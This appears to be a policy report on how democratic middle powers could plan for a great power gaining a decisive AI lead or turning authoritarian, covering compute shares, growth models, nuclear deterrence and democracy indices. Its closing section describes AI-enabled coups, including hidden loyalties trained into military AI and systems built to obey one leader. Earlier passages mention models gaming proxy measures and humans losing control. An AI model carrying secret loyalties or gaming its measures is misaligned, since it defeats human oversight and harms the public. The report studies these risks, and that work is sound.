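# How democratic middle powers could prepare for a great power that gains a decisive AI advantage or turns authoritarian

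## The two events, and the countries that would have to plan for them

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Other democracies mostly buy AI from those companies, and many also depend on the United States for defence. Two events could upset this arrangement. One great power could gain a lead in AI so large that no other state can contest it, or a great power that democracies depend on could stop being a democracy. Both could also happen together, since a government with far better AI than anyone else might need its voters, courts and allies less than before.

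Governments can plan for either event, as they do for pandemics or the loss of a gas supplier, by deciding in advance how they would respond and building what the response would need. This planning falls mainly to mid-sized democracies, which have enough money, industry and diplomatic weight to make some preparations but not enough to build the best AI alone.

### Who counts as a middle power

A middle power usually means a state that has real economic, technical or diplomatic weight but cannot sustain frontier AI development alone. Frontier AI is AI at or near the best capability that exists at the time. The main democratic middle powers are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the UK and the members of the EU.

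Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a "middle power" is. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that some classify states by military and material strength, others by regional influence, by conduct in international bodies or by how a state describes itself. Writers on AI have tried to narrow the term. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, uses the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. This is quick to apply, but it includes Russia and Saudi Arabia and excludes Switzerland and Singapore. Astralis Foundation names both Switzerland and Singapore in its funding call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, and says it has no fixed list.

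Schwab and colleagues instead define the group by its position in the AI economy. An AI middle power hosts no frontier developer but influences how others deploy, buy and regulate the models. They set the frontier at 10^26 computing operations to train a model, the threshold in a Californian law. Outside estimates put both Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below that threshold on 30 July 2026, so both countries counted as middle powers. The definition also includes Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, because they are drafting or passing AI rules of some consequence. For contingency planning, however, a country's dependence on American chips and American protection matters more than the threshold. France would leave the group on the day Mistral trained a large enough model, even though it would be as dependent as before.

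### What could happen

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all others and to keep that position indefinitely. Keeping the position is harder than gaining it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested one four years later. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* gives a reason why an AI lead might last longer. Authoritarian rule can end when leaders die, foreign powers intervene or citizens rebel, but a global regime that came to power through AI could become resistant to all of these. This is a funder's view of what is plausible, and nobody has been able to test it.

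A state turns authoritarian when it loses free elections, independent courts or limits on the executive. China's present government has never had them, so of the two great powers only the United States can turn authoritarian today.

Either event could cause a hegemonic transition. The term covers a change in which state dominates the international order, as when the United States replaced Britain in the twentieth century. It also covers a change in how the dominant state treats its allies. In the second case no new power rises, and the allies may find it harder to tell when the change happened.

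The cases a US ally might face differ in which great power leads in AI, whether that power is democratic, and whether its lead is decisive.

| Leader in AI | Its government | If the lead is not decisive | If the lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democratic | Defence treaties and ordinary contracts apply | Treaties apply, but none obliges the US to share its AI |
| United States | Authoritarian | Treaties stay in force, with no clause for this case | No clause for this case, and the ally has little to resist with |
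| China | Authoritarian | US treaties cover an armed attack on the ally | US treaties apply, but the protector is weaker than the attacker |
| China | Democratic | No defence treaty with China; the US ones still apply | No defence treaty with China, and the ally relies on its goodwill |

The North Atlantic Treaty and the American treaties with Japan, South Korea and Australia all concern armed attack from outside. Allied armies have spent decades planning for such an attack, and their plans suit a hostile China with a modest lead in AI but are poorly suited to the second row of the table. The preamble to the North Atlantic Treaty mentions democracy, but the treaty has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member that abandons it. A member that objects can leave with a year's notice. NATO has included dictatorships, in Portugal from the alliance's founding until 1974 and in Greece from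 1967 to 1974, but neither country led the alliance or supplied the others with essential technology. An ally may have a secret military plan for an authoritarian United States, but the public treaties provide very little basis for one.

### What a contingency plan contains

A contingency plan specifies an event, the signs that it is coming, a response, and what must be built before the response can work. For example, a Canadian ministry might plan for losing access to American AI models. The event, or trigger, would be an order from Washington that cuts off foreign users. Signs might include new licence rules for foreign customers, or longer delays between a model's release in the United States and its release abroad. The ministry could respond by switching to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. How much it would lose by switching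 depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives.

The ministry would also need chips, electricity, engineers and software that its staff had already tried out. Large data centres take years to build, so a government that waits for the trigger before starting construction will be too late. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, assumes that if Europe had decided in 2026 to host much more AI computing, most of the extra capacity would start running only in 2030 or 2031.

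Ordinary AI strategy, by contrast, aims to gain the most from AI on the assumption that suppliers will go on supplying. Chatham House, for instance, suggests that countries with industrial strengths specialise until they dominate one segment of the AI supply chain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rejects both trying to match the great powers at everything and retreating into self-sufficiency, and instead favours building enough capacity to preserve a choice. This advice can also serve a contingency plan, since a country that dominates a segment has something to withhold. But spending under an ordinary strategy has to promise growth or better services, while a contingency plan, like insurance, may call for spending on things the country hopes never to use.

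National strategies also give an incomplete picture of what a country has. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compared 117 policy and regulatory documents with a map of the supply chain that has 14 layers and 137 elements. The documents tended to name familiar end products, such as language models, and to omit materials, packaging and networking hardware. In some countries, the positions named in policy differed from those the government holds. A planner who relied on the strategy alone would overlook things the country could use under pressure.

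Scenario planning comes closer, but a scenario becomes a contingency plan only when someone attaches a response to it. The special report *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a range of possible futures and urges governments to assess the most challenging ones at once. Leicht partly attaches responses to the three scenarios he sketches. In the first, the great powers withhold their best models and a middle power must win a patron's trust. In the second, they sell AI like oil and a middle power mainly needs revenue. In the third, the United States restricts access while China sells cheaply to everyone.

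*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest assessment of readiness, and it covers Europe's preparedness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. It considers whether governments can follow developments at the frontier, how strong Europe's position in the AI supply chain is, and how well its policies would hold up. It concludes that Europe is underprepared. European AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and policy was fragmented between Brussels and the member states. It recommends a further report, commissioned by the President of the European Commission, but does not set out which events should trigger a response or what the response should be.

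### Starting positions

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI, is the easiest part of the balance to measure. The newest figures come from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is still growing. It reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a report from Taipei, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

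Many policy papers still use an older set of figures. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gave the United States about 75%, China 15% and the EU 5%. The US and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI data on clusters of AI chips up to May 2025. The newer estimate uses a different method, so the drop from 15% to 10% is not good evidence that China's share has declined. China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11% by electrical power but only about 5% by computing performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. China is far behind the United States in all of these estimates.

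Europe 2031 estimates Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from the 6 or 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. It forecasts a rise to 8% in 2028 and a fall to slightly above 5% by 2031, with about 11% for all countries outside Europe, the United States and China. Pooling resources would still leave middle powers far behind the United States. Abecassis and colleagues counted 79,000 "H100-equivalents" (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip) in the other G7 countries combined in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. Their count is far from complete, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the ratio of about one to fourteen is more useful than the totals.

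These shares are based on where the chips are located, and ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the capacity counted as European or Japanese therefore belongs to companies subject to American law.

The developers of frontier models are concentrated in the same two countries. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's database of notable models, which runs to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. China is a distant second in hardware. It has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American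 one. Chinese models do much better than this would suggest, and regularly appear soon after the American models they compete with. Still, if a decisive lead comes from compute, the United States is more likely to gain it. This is awkward for an American ally, because the top two rows of the table are then the ones to worry about, and its treaties were written to deal with an attacker from outside the alliance.

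Middle powers hold some things that both great powers need. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. It is less certain whether governments can use such positions. Liu and Turobov record nine supply-chain positions for companies headquartered in Switzerland but only one on Swiss soil, while Vietnam has one through its own companies and four on its territory. They warn that a government doesn't necessarily control a position just because the company is headquartered in its country or operates there.

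Talent is the other asset that writers often mention. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who left long ago for American laboratories, so it is a better measure of the talent middle powers might win back than of the talent they have now. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, reports that the United States and China are extending their lead in producing and attracting top researchers, while the rest of Asia is rising and Europe is faltering.

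### AI sovereignty

Governments often call their goal AI sovereignty. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and propose two rough measures, each between 0 and 1. The first is the share of a nation's AI computing power that it controls itself. The second is the same share for frontier models, calculated for each generation. They compare AI to air power, where a country that buys its aircraft can have a strong air force but always relies on the seller.

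A country can score high and still be weak in AI. One that runs a fifth of its AI on its own machines and rents the rest scores 0.2 on the first measure. If it cancels the rentals, its score rises to 1, but it has only a fifth of the computing power it had before. For this reason, Clancy and Naugle measure national power in AI separately. Abecassis and colleagues describe the same problem as a choice between dependency and weakness. States that adopt American or Chinese systems risk data theft, restricted service and withheld capabilities, while states that hold back fall behind in productivity, science and defence.

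### From essays to a funded field

Research on these questions is very new. Leicht published his essay in July 2025 and ended it by urging middle powers to look much more closely at how the great powers planned to share or withhold AI. The memo by Abecassis and colleagues followed in November, and the European preparedness study in December. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and a third co-author argued in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. By that autumn there were legal surveys, supply-chain inventories and think-tank strategies written specifically for middle powers.

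The Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, then offered around $10 million for work on how middle powers can stay relevant to the AI transition and help make it safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and applications closed on 23 October 2026. The call for applications was based on the view that AI able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and that the first such systems will almost certainly come from the United States or China.

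The field is also small. Of the six advisors the Astralis Foundation lists, Leicht wrote the July 2025 essay, Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the November memo, and Max Negele and Lucía Velasco worked on both the memo and the European study. When these works agree, as they do on how exposed middle powers are, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if people had reached the same view separately.

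## How a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage, and how much warning there would be

People who expect AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage usually argue that AI will take over the work of improving AI. The developer with the best AI would then improve fastest, so its lead would grow. Its government would turn that lead into economic output and weapons, and eventually no rival could resist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. The paper also describes an extinction doctrine, in which humans lose control of the AI, and a replacement doctrine, in which AI does much of today's human work but gives no state the means to overpower the rest.

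### When AI does the research

The pace of human researchers limits how fast AI improves today. They choose what to try, write code, wait for experiments and judge the results. AI that could do this work could run as thousands of copies at once, and each improved model would speed up work on the next. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect that if chips or electricity ran short, AI would help ease the shortage, for example by designing faster chips.

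Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published figures showing that AI made 91.3% of its code changes by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9% of the proposals to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning that a human had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. Staff steered, corrected or partly rewrote the rest. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

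AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why. If work that takes up a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then runs about 1.6 times faster, and even instant coding would raise this only to 1.7. Researchers spend the rest of the time deciding what to test, waiting for chips and training large models, which takes months.

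Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more confident on 29 November, when he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the latest models and in their faster release (reported in Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, had written in September that progress had sped up since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the research (reported in 凤凰网 2026, *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议*).

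These remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can contribute a great deal to each model while people and chips still set the overall pace, and the pace may have changed since Google did its assessment. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, since a company can hold back several variants of one generation and release them close together. A company also has some reason to play down a danger in a safety report and to play up a success in an interview about new products. Of these statements, only the October report rests on a published assessment, which found no significant speed-up.

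Full automation might not produce runaway progress either. Huxiu gives two reasons besides the time hardware takes. First, the easy discoveries are made early, so later gains need many more experiments and progress may follow an S-shaped curve. Second, AI can check its own work in a game or a formal proof, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a new scientific idea is good. A model that grades itself by a substitute measure may learn to score well on it while its real ability declines.

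### Whether the lead would widen

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) contains the strongest version of the claim that leads would grow. It argues that once AI has mostly automated the bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only increase. A follower might fall further behind even if it copied as quickly as before. If it stayed six months behind while research became four times faster, it would be behind by what used to be two years of progress.

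Recent experience points the other way. In September 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a composite index of AI ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model of that class had scored 30. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. It adds that this equalises access only for now, because leading companies are trying harder to protect what they have.

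Google's recovery shows that one rich American company can catch up with another. It is weak evidence that a middle power could do the same, because Google is one of the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute. Open models are more relevant, but their developers learn largely from models that others have released, and they would have much less to learn from if the leader kept its best model for its own research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks, spying and copying happen at human speed, which may be too slow once AI does the research.

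*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed attempt to separate temporary leads from lasting ones. It models two rival economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. One number describes how the quality gap changes by itself. If it is negative, copying shrinks the gap, and if it is positive, the existing gap causes further widening. Sytsma varies this number from −0.30 to 0.50 a year.

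AI software now improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, equivalent to doubling every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times faster, that half of software progress matters for quality, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying by rivals. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to get the upper limit of 0.50. Nobody has measured the share that remains after copying, which is what the two camps disagree about.

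Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The economies converged in about 20% of them. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how freely capital could move, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To get that far ahead, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on which values Sytsma chose to test. Every value between −0.30 and 0.50 had the same chance, so five-eighths of the runs assumed from the start that the gap would widen by itself. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. In nearly all of the remaining 4%, the leader reinvested its extra income in hardware until the follower could not keep up, so a country could in principle become dominant without an intelligence explosion.

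### From better AI to a bigger economy

A government can turn AI into power only through factories, power stations, laboratories and armed forces, and most of these take longer to build than software. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled away from other economies after centuries of similarly slow growth. The research group Forethought examines the extreme case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

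Forethought argues that once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a larger economy could pull further ahead of a smaller one, whereas two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. A country could invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output to invest, so growth would speed up as the economy grew. Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. If two isolated economies, one four times as large as the other, begin with annual growth of 4% and 1%, then after 20 years the larger will have grown fivefold and the smaller by a quarter, making the larger 16 times the size of the smaller.

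A group of trading countries grows like one large economy, however, so Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, so the estimate works only if the multiplier applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. No country is self-sufficient, and Forethought acknowledges that breaking off trade might cut output severely for a while. It thinks a determined leader might accept that loss, or threaten to break off trade to get better terms.

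Forethought takes more seriously the objection that technology would spread. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. For instance, AI systems from competing American companies might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories. Germany would then have the robots, and German companies might keep much of the profit. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

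Such an effort would be hard for a democracy with many competing companies. Forethought considers two other cases more likely: an American-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian states, and a small group that seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to control the economy. US allies would belong to the bloc in the first case but might be excluded in the second. An authoritarian turn in the United States could therefore make its economic lead last longer and make that lead more dangerous.

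Resources in space could make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after others caught up in technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources.

### How fast one country could pull ahead

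How soon a country could dominate world output depends heavily on how much faster it grows than the rest of the world. Suppose a country produces 25% of world output and grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. Its output starts at one third of everyone else's, and this ratio grows by a factor of about 1.26 (1.30/1.03) each year. The country passes half of world output when the ratio reaches 1, after about 5 years (ln 3/ln 1.262). It passes 90% when the ratio reaches 9, after about 14 years.

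| Leader's yearly growth | Everyone else's | Years to half of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 15% | 9 | 27 |
| 12% | 3% | 13 | 39 |
| 4.3% | 3% | 88 | 263 |

The 30% figure comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks such growth is possible in the coming decade. Amodei has suggested 10% to 15%. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports both estimates. Most economists expect much less. The last row assumes that only the leader gains an extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, the top of an OECD range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) cites that figure and a still lower projection of 1.5% more output in total by 2035. The economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for that paper gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, in which they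 predicted major increases in growth. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects older forecasts, including an extra 1.5% a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8% from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

The second row assumes that other countries can use the leader's AI. This is plausible if they keep access, because companies that invent general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the benefit, as *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* points out. Access roughly doubles the time before the leader dominates but does not prevent dominance, since the leader still grows twice as fast.

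The calculation leaves out a great deal. It assumes constant growth rates, although growth might accelerate or run into shortages of energy and materials. It excludes trade, even though an economy growing at 30% would buy far more from its neighbours. It credits output to the country where it is produced, regardless of who owns the factories. It measures only total output, and a huge economy might still lack an essential machine. It also omits the reactions of other governments, which might withhold supplies or go to war.

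A large share of output also does not necessarily give a country control over others. In the first row, the rest of the world produces about 50% more after 14 years than it does today. A middle power in that world would be richer and could still defend itself against most neighbours, but it would have little chance against the leader if the leader had spent even a small part of its new output on weapons.

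### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that economic dominance would become military dominance. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a decisive advantage is possible only if the leader can reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires meeting many demanding technical conditions. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's opposite view, that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Which view is right depends on whether AI could find hidden weapons, shoot down those that survive a first strike, or stop the order to launch.

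Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI could combine sonar, satellite images and readings from underwater drones, and might recognise traces too faint for human analysts. But seawater absorbs light and radio waves over short distances, and software cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. A sighting also goes out of date quickly, because a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres a day later. An attacker would have to track every submarine at sea continuously and strike them all at nearly the same moment.

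Missile defence looks more promising for a country with enormous industrial capacity. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and targeting, and imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But an almost perfect defence would not be enough. If an attack destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 300 warheads, 15 would remain. If interceptors had a 90% chance of stopping each one, they would have only about a one in five chance of stopping all 15. The country under attack can lower that chance further with decoys, or with weapons that fly low under the radar. It would also see thousands of interceptors being deployed and have time to respond.

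A cyberattack on command systems would need less industrial capacity and might give less warning. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can disconnect these systems from outside networks. This helps but does not fully protect them, since the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in an Iranian plant whose control systems were offline. Still, an attacker cannot fully test a cyberweapon in advance, and a partial failure could bring the retaliation that the attack was meant to prevent. Delaney thinks that more exotic methods, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers, would probably also leave dozens of usable warheads.

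Nuclear deterrence between great powers seems likely to survive the early stages of a lead. An attacker would need to defeat its rival's submarines, land-based missiles and aircraft all at once, and be confident beforehand that it could. After ten years of very fast growth, a leader with sensors across the oceans and a vast missile defence might meet both conditions.

Most middle powers have less protection than this debate suggests. Among the main democratic middle powers, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and the others rely on the United States to deter attackers. An AI lead far too small to overcome China's nuclear arsenal might be enough to coerce Canada or Japan. If the United States held that lead, its nuclear guarantee would not protect them.

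### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the great powers will race towards superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, unless they agree to stop. The race can end in three ways: one state gains a decisive advantage, humans lose control of the AI, or a state that is falling behind starts a major war. Middle powers have little chance of winning the race and cannot stop it alone, so they may ally with one great power and hope it wins, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager.

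Relying on a patron works only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war on the way. If each of these had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about a third. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron later violated its sovereignty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a change in international relations from anarchy to hierarchy.

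The reasoning depends on the assumption that access to AI overwhelmingly determines what happens between states. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* itself treats the future as much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research. It warns that even then, middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in a great power automated much of their economies.

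Many US allies have in effect already made the bet, through alliances they joined for other reasons. Leaving those alliances would not obviously improve their odds, but they can reduce their losses if the bet fails. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends building up industries that powerful AI would need, such as robots, batteries and semiconductors, and advises against trying to develop frontier AI.

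### What outsiders could see

Early warning makes a large difference in Sytsma's simulations. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader's income is five times its own before restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and hardware. When the technology gap was self-reinforcing, a medium-strength package of restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only 6% of cases and a strong one in 12%. Strong action taken earlier succeeded in about 25%. When the lead came from reinvestment alone, the medium package worked in 68% of cases even after the delay. A fivefold income gap would show up in ordinary economic statistics, but by then it would be too late for most responses to a self-reinforcing lead.

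Sytsma recommends watching how much success leads to further success, instead of waiting for a model to pass some threshold. Outsiders can observe part of this. Customs records show where chips go, satellites show new data centres, and company accounts show how much revenue goes back into hardware. Anyone can test released models and measure how quickly competitors match them. If rivals took longer to match each new generation of the leader's models, the gap would probably be widening.

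The most useful warning signs are inside the companies: how good the unreleased models are, how much research those models do without help, and whether the time between real advances is shrinking. A foreign government could track, for example, the share of code proposals at Google DeepMind that ran almost without human help, which was 11.9%, if Google kept publishing it. But a company could stop publishing such figures at any time, and a government that took over the research would probably classify it.

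Delaney expects the takeoff to last months or years, long enough for a capable intelligence service to notice, but warns that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could surprise everyone. Governments may also find it easier to see the change than to agree on what it means, because research is automated gradually, with no obvious point at which to react. Clear warning also carries a risk because, according to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a great power that can clearly see it is losing is more likely to attack its rival's AI programme.

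A few months' warning would not give a middle power enough time to build data centres, but its government could still activate agreements, move essential services to other AI models or secure supplies it had already arranged.

Britain can probably track progress in frontier AI better than most middle powers. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, some before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. Its staff can compare each model with the last and may notice a jump in ability before the public does. But they depend on what companies submit, and a company might never submit a model it built only for its own research. An American government that wanted secrecy could also tell the companies to stop cooperating. Other middle powers would learn only what Britain was free to share.

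Testing a finished model also reveals little about the pace of the research that produced it. Google's October report has sections on independent external testing for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none for automated AI research. Evaluators who work inside a company could learn more. In September Anthropic offered outside teams nearly the same access as its employees to follow its training and development over time, and OpenAI said it would support similar reviews, according to 凤凰网. Middle powers could seek places for their own experts on such teams, with permission to tell their governments if research speeds up sharply.

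## How allies would recognise an authoritarian turn in a great power

An authoritarian turn is harder to date than a lead in AI, which leaves traces that engineers can measure. Elected governments usually bring such a turn about through laws, appointments and budgets while continuing to hold elections. Political scientists call this process executive aggrandisement, and unlike a military coup, it has no single day on which democracy ends. A ruling party might retire older judges early and choose their successors, appoint loyalists to run the media regulator, and send tax inspectors to its critics. Hungary's government, for example, cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 in 2012. Many such steps are legal, and some have precedents in healthy democracies.

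Allies have several reasons to react late. Their diplomats' and officers' counterparts may keep cooperating as usual, and the first government to complain risks being the only one punished. Waiting also often works. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that countries later reversed about 70% of the declines in democracy in the current worldwide wave, mostly around the end of the first electoral cycle. Some of these recoveries are weak, however. The report lists Thailand among the current reversals, though the country has remained autocratic throughout.

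The EU was slow to act even against Hungary, a small member that depended on its money, and no American ally has comparable leverage over Washington. Viktor Orbán became prime minister in 2010, but the European Parliament began the procedure for suspending Hungary's voting rights only in 2018, and member states first froze EU funds over the rule of law in December 2022.

### Measuring democracy

Two yearly indices give allies a common starting point. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to score hundreds of features of its political system, typically with five or more experts for each. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines two parts. The electoral part, E, covers free elections and freedom of speech and association. The liberal part, L, covers courts, legislative checks on the executive and equality before the law.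 The formula is:

LDI = 0.25·E^1.585 + 0.25·L + 0.5·E^1.585·L

The last term raises the scores of countries that do well on both parts. A country with perfect elections and no limits on its government would score only 0.25. In 2025 the United States had 0.74 for E and 0.75 for L, which gives an overall score of about 0.57.

Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores 25 questions on political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 4 and adds up the scores. Outside analysts propose the scores, and Freedom House staff and advisers settle them by consensus. The newest scores from V-Dem and Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) cover 2025.

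| Country | V-Dem, 0 to 1 | V-Dem rank of 179 | Freedom House, 0 to 100 | Freedom House label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.57, down from 0.75 | 51st | 81, down from 84 | Free |
| China | 0.04 | 171st | 9, unchanged | Not Free |

V-Dem and Freedom House agree on China, and on the direction of change in the United States, but not on its size. V-Dem gives much more weight to checks on the president than Freedom House does. Its US score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom House still gave the United States full marks for its presidential and congressional elections, but only 2 out of 4 on whether elected representatives determine policy. V-Dem no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy, which it had been for over 50 years. Freedom House still calls it free, but found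 no sharper fall in any other country with that label.

V-Dem's own leaders disagree about how to present the results, mostly those on the worldwide trend. In a commentary printed in the same report, four of its five principal investigators object to "inflated language", to averages dominated by populous countries and to arbitrary boundaries between regime types. But they stand behind the data and call the American decline the big story of the year.

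V-Dem puts the American score between 0.51 and 0.62 with 68% credibility, so even the upper figure is far below the previous year's. Of 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789, only 36 show a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. Nord and colleagues find that a similar fall took more than four years in Hungary under Orbán and about a decade in India and Türkiye. It is harder to rule out that experts who follow the same news share the same mistake, which averaging their answers would not remove.

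The indices are also too slow to give early warning. V-Dem describes each country as it was on 31 December and published its latest report in March, so a change in January 2025 appeared about fourteen months later. The American figure for 2025 is still based on the 2024 vote because V-Dem scores the quality of elections only in election years. The next edition will be the first to cover the congressional elections of November 2026.

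### What AI adds

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers got into the parliament building and voted within hours to end it, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence on people. An AI system doing the work of a soldier or an official would not resign, leak documents or go on strike unless its developers had made it capable of refusing.

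*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, describes three ways to stage a coup using AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. A head of state could replace staff who serve the law with AI that obeys him personally. Someone inside an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The report argues that heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

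*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to seizing power: plotters subvert the existing armed forces, a private group builds its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. Allies might have months or years to notice an elected leader doing this, but a coup by either of the other routes might be over in days. The best early clues are probably in government contracts, which might show who can change a military system's instructions, whether the system refuses illegal orders, and whether the legislature has access to AI as good as the president's.

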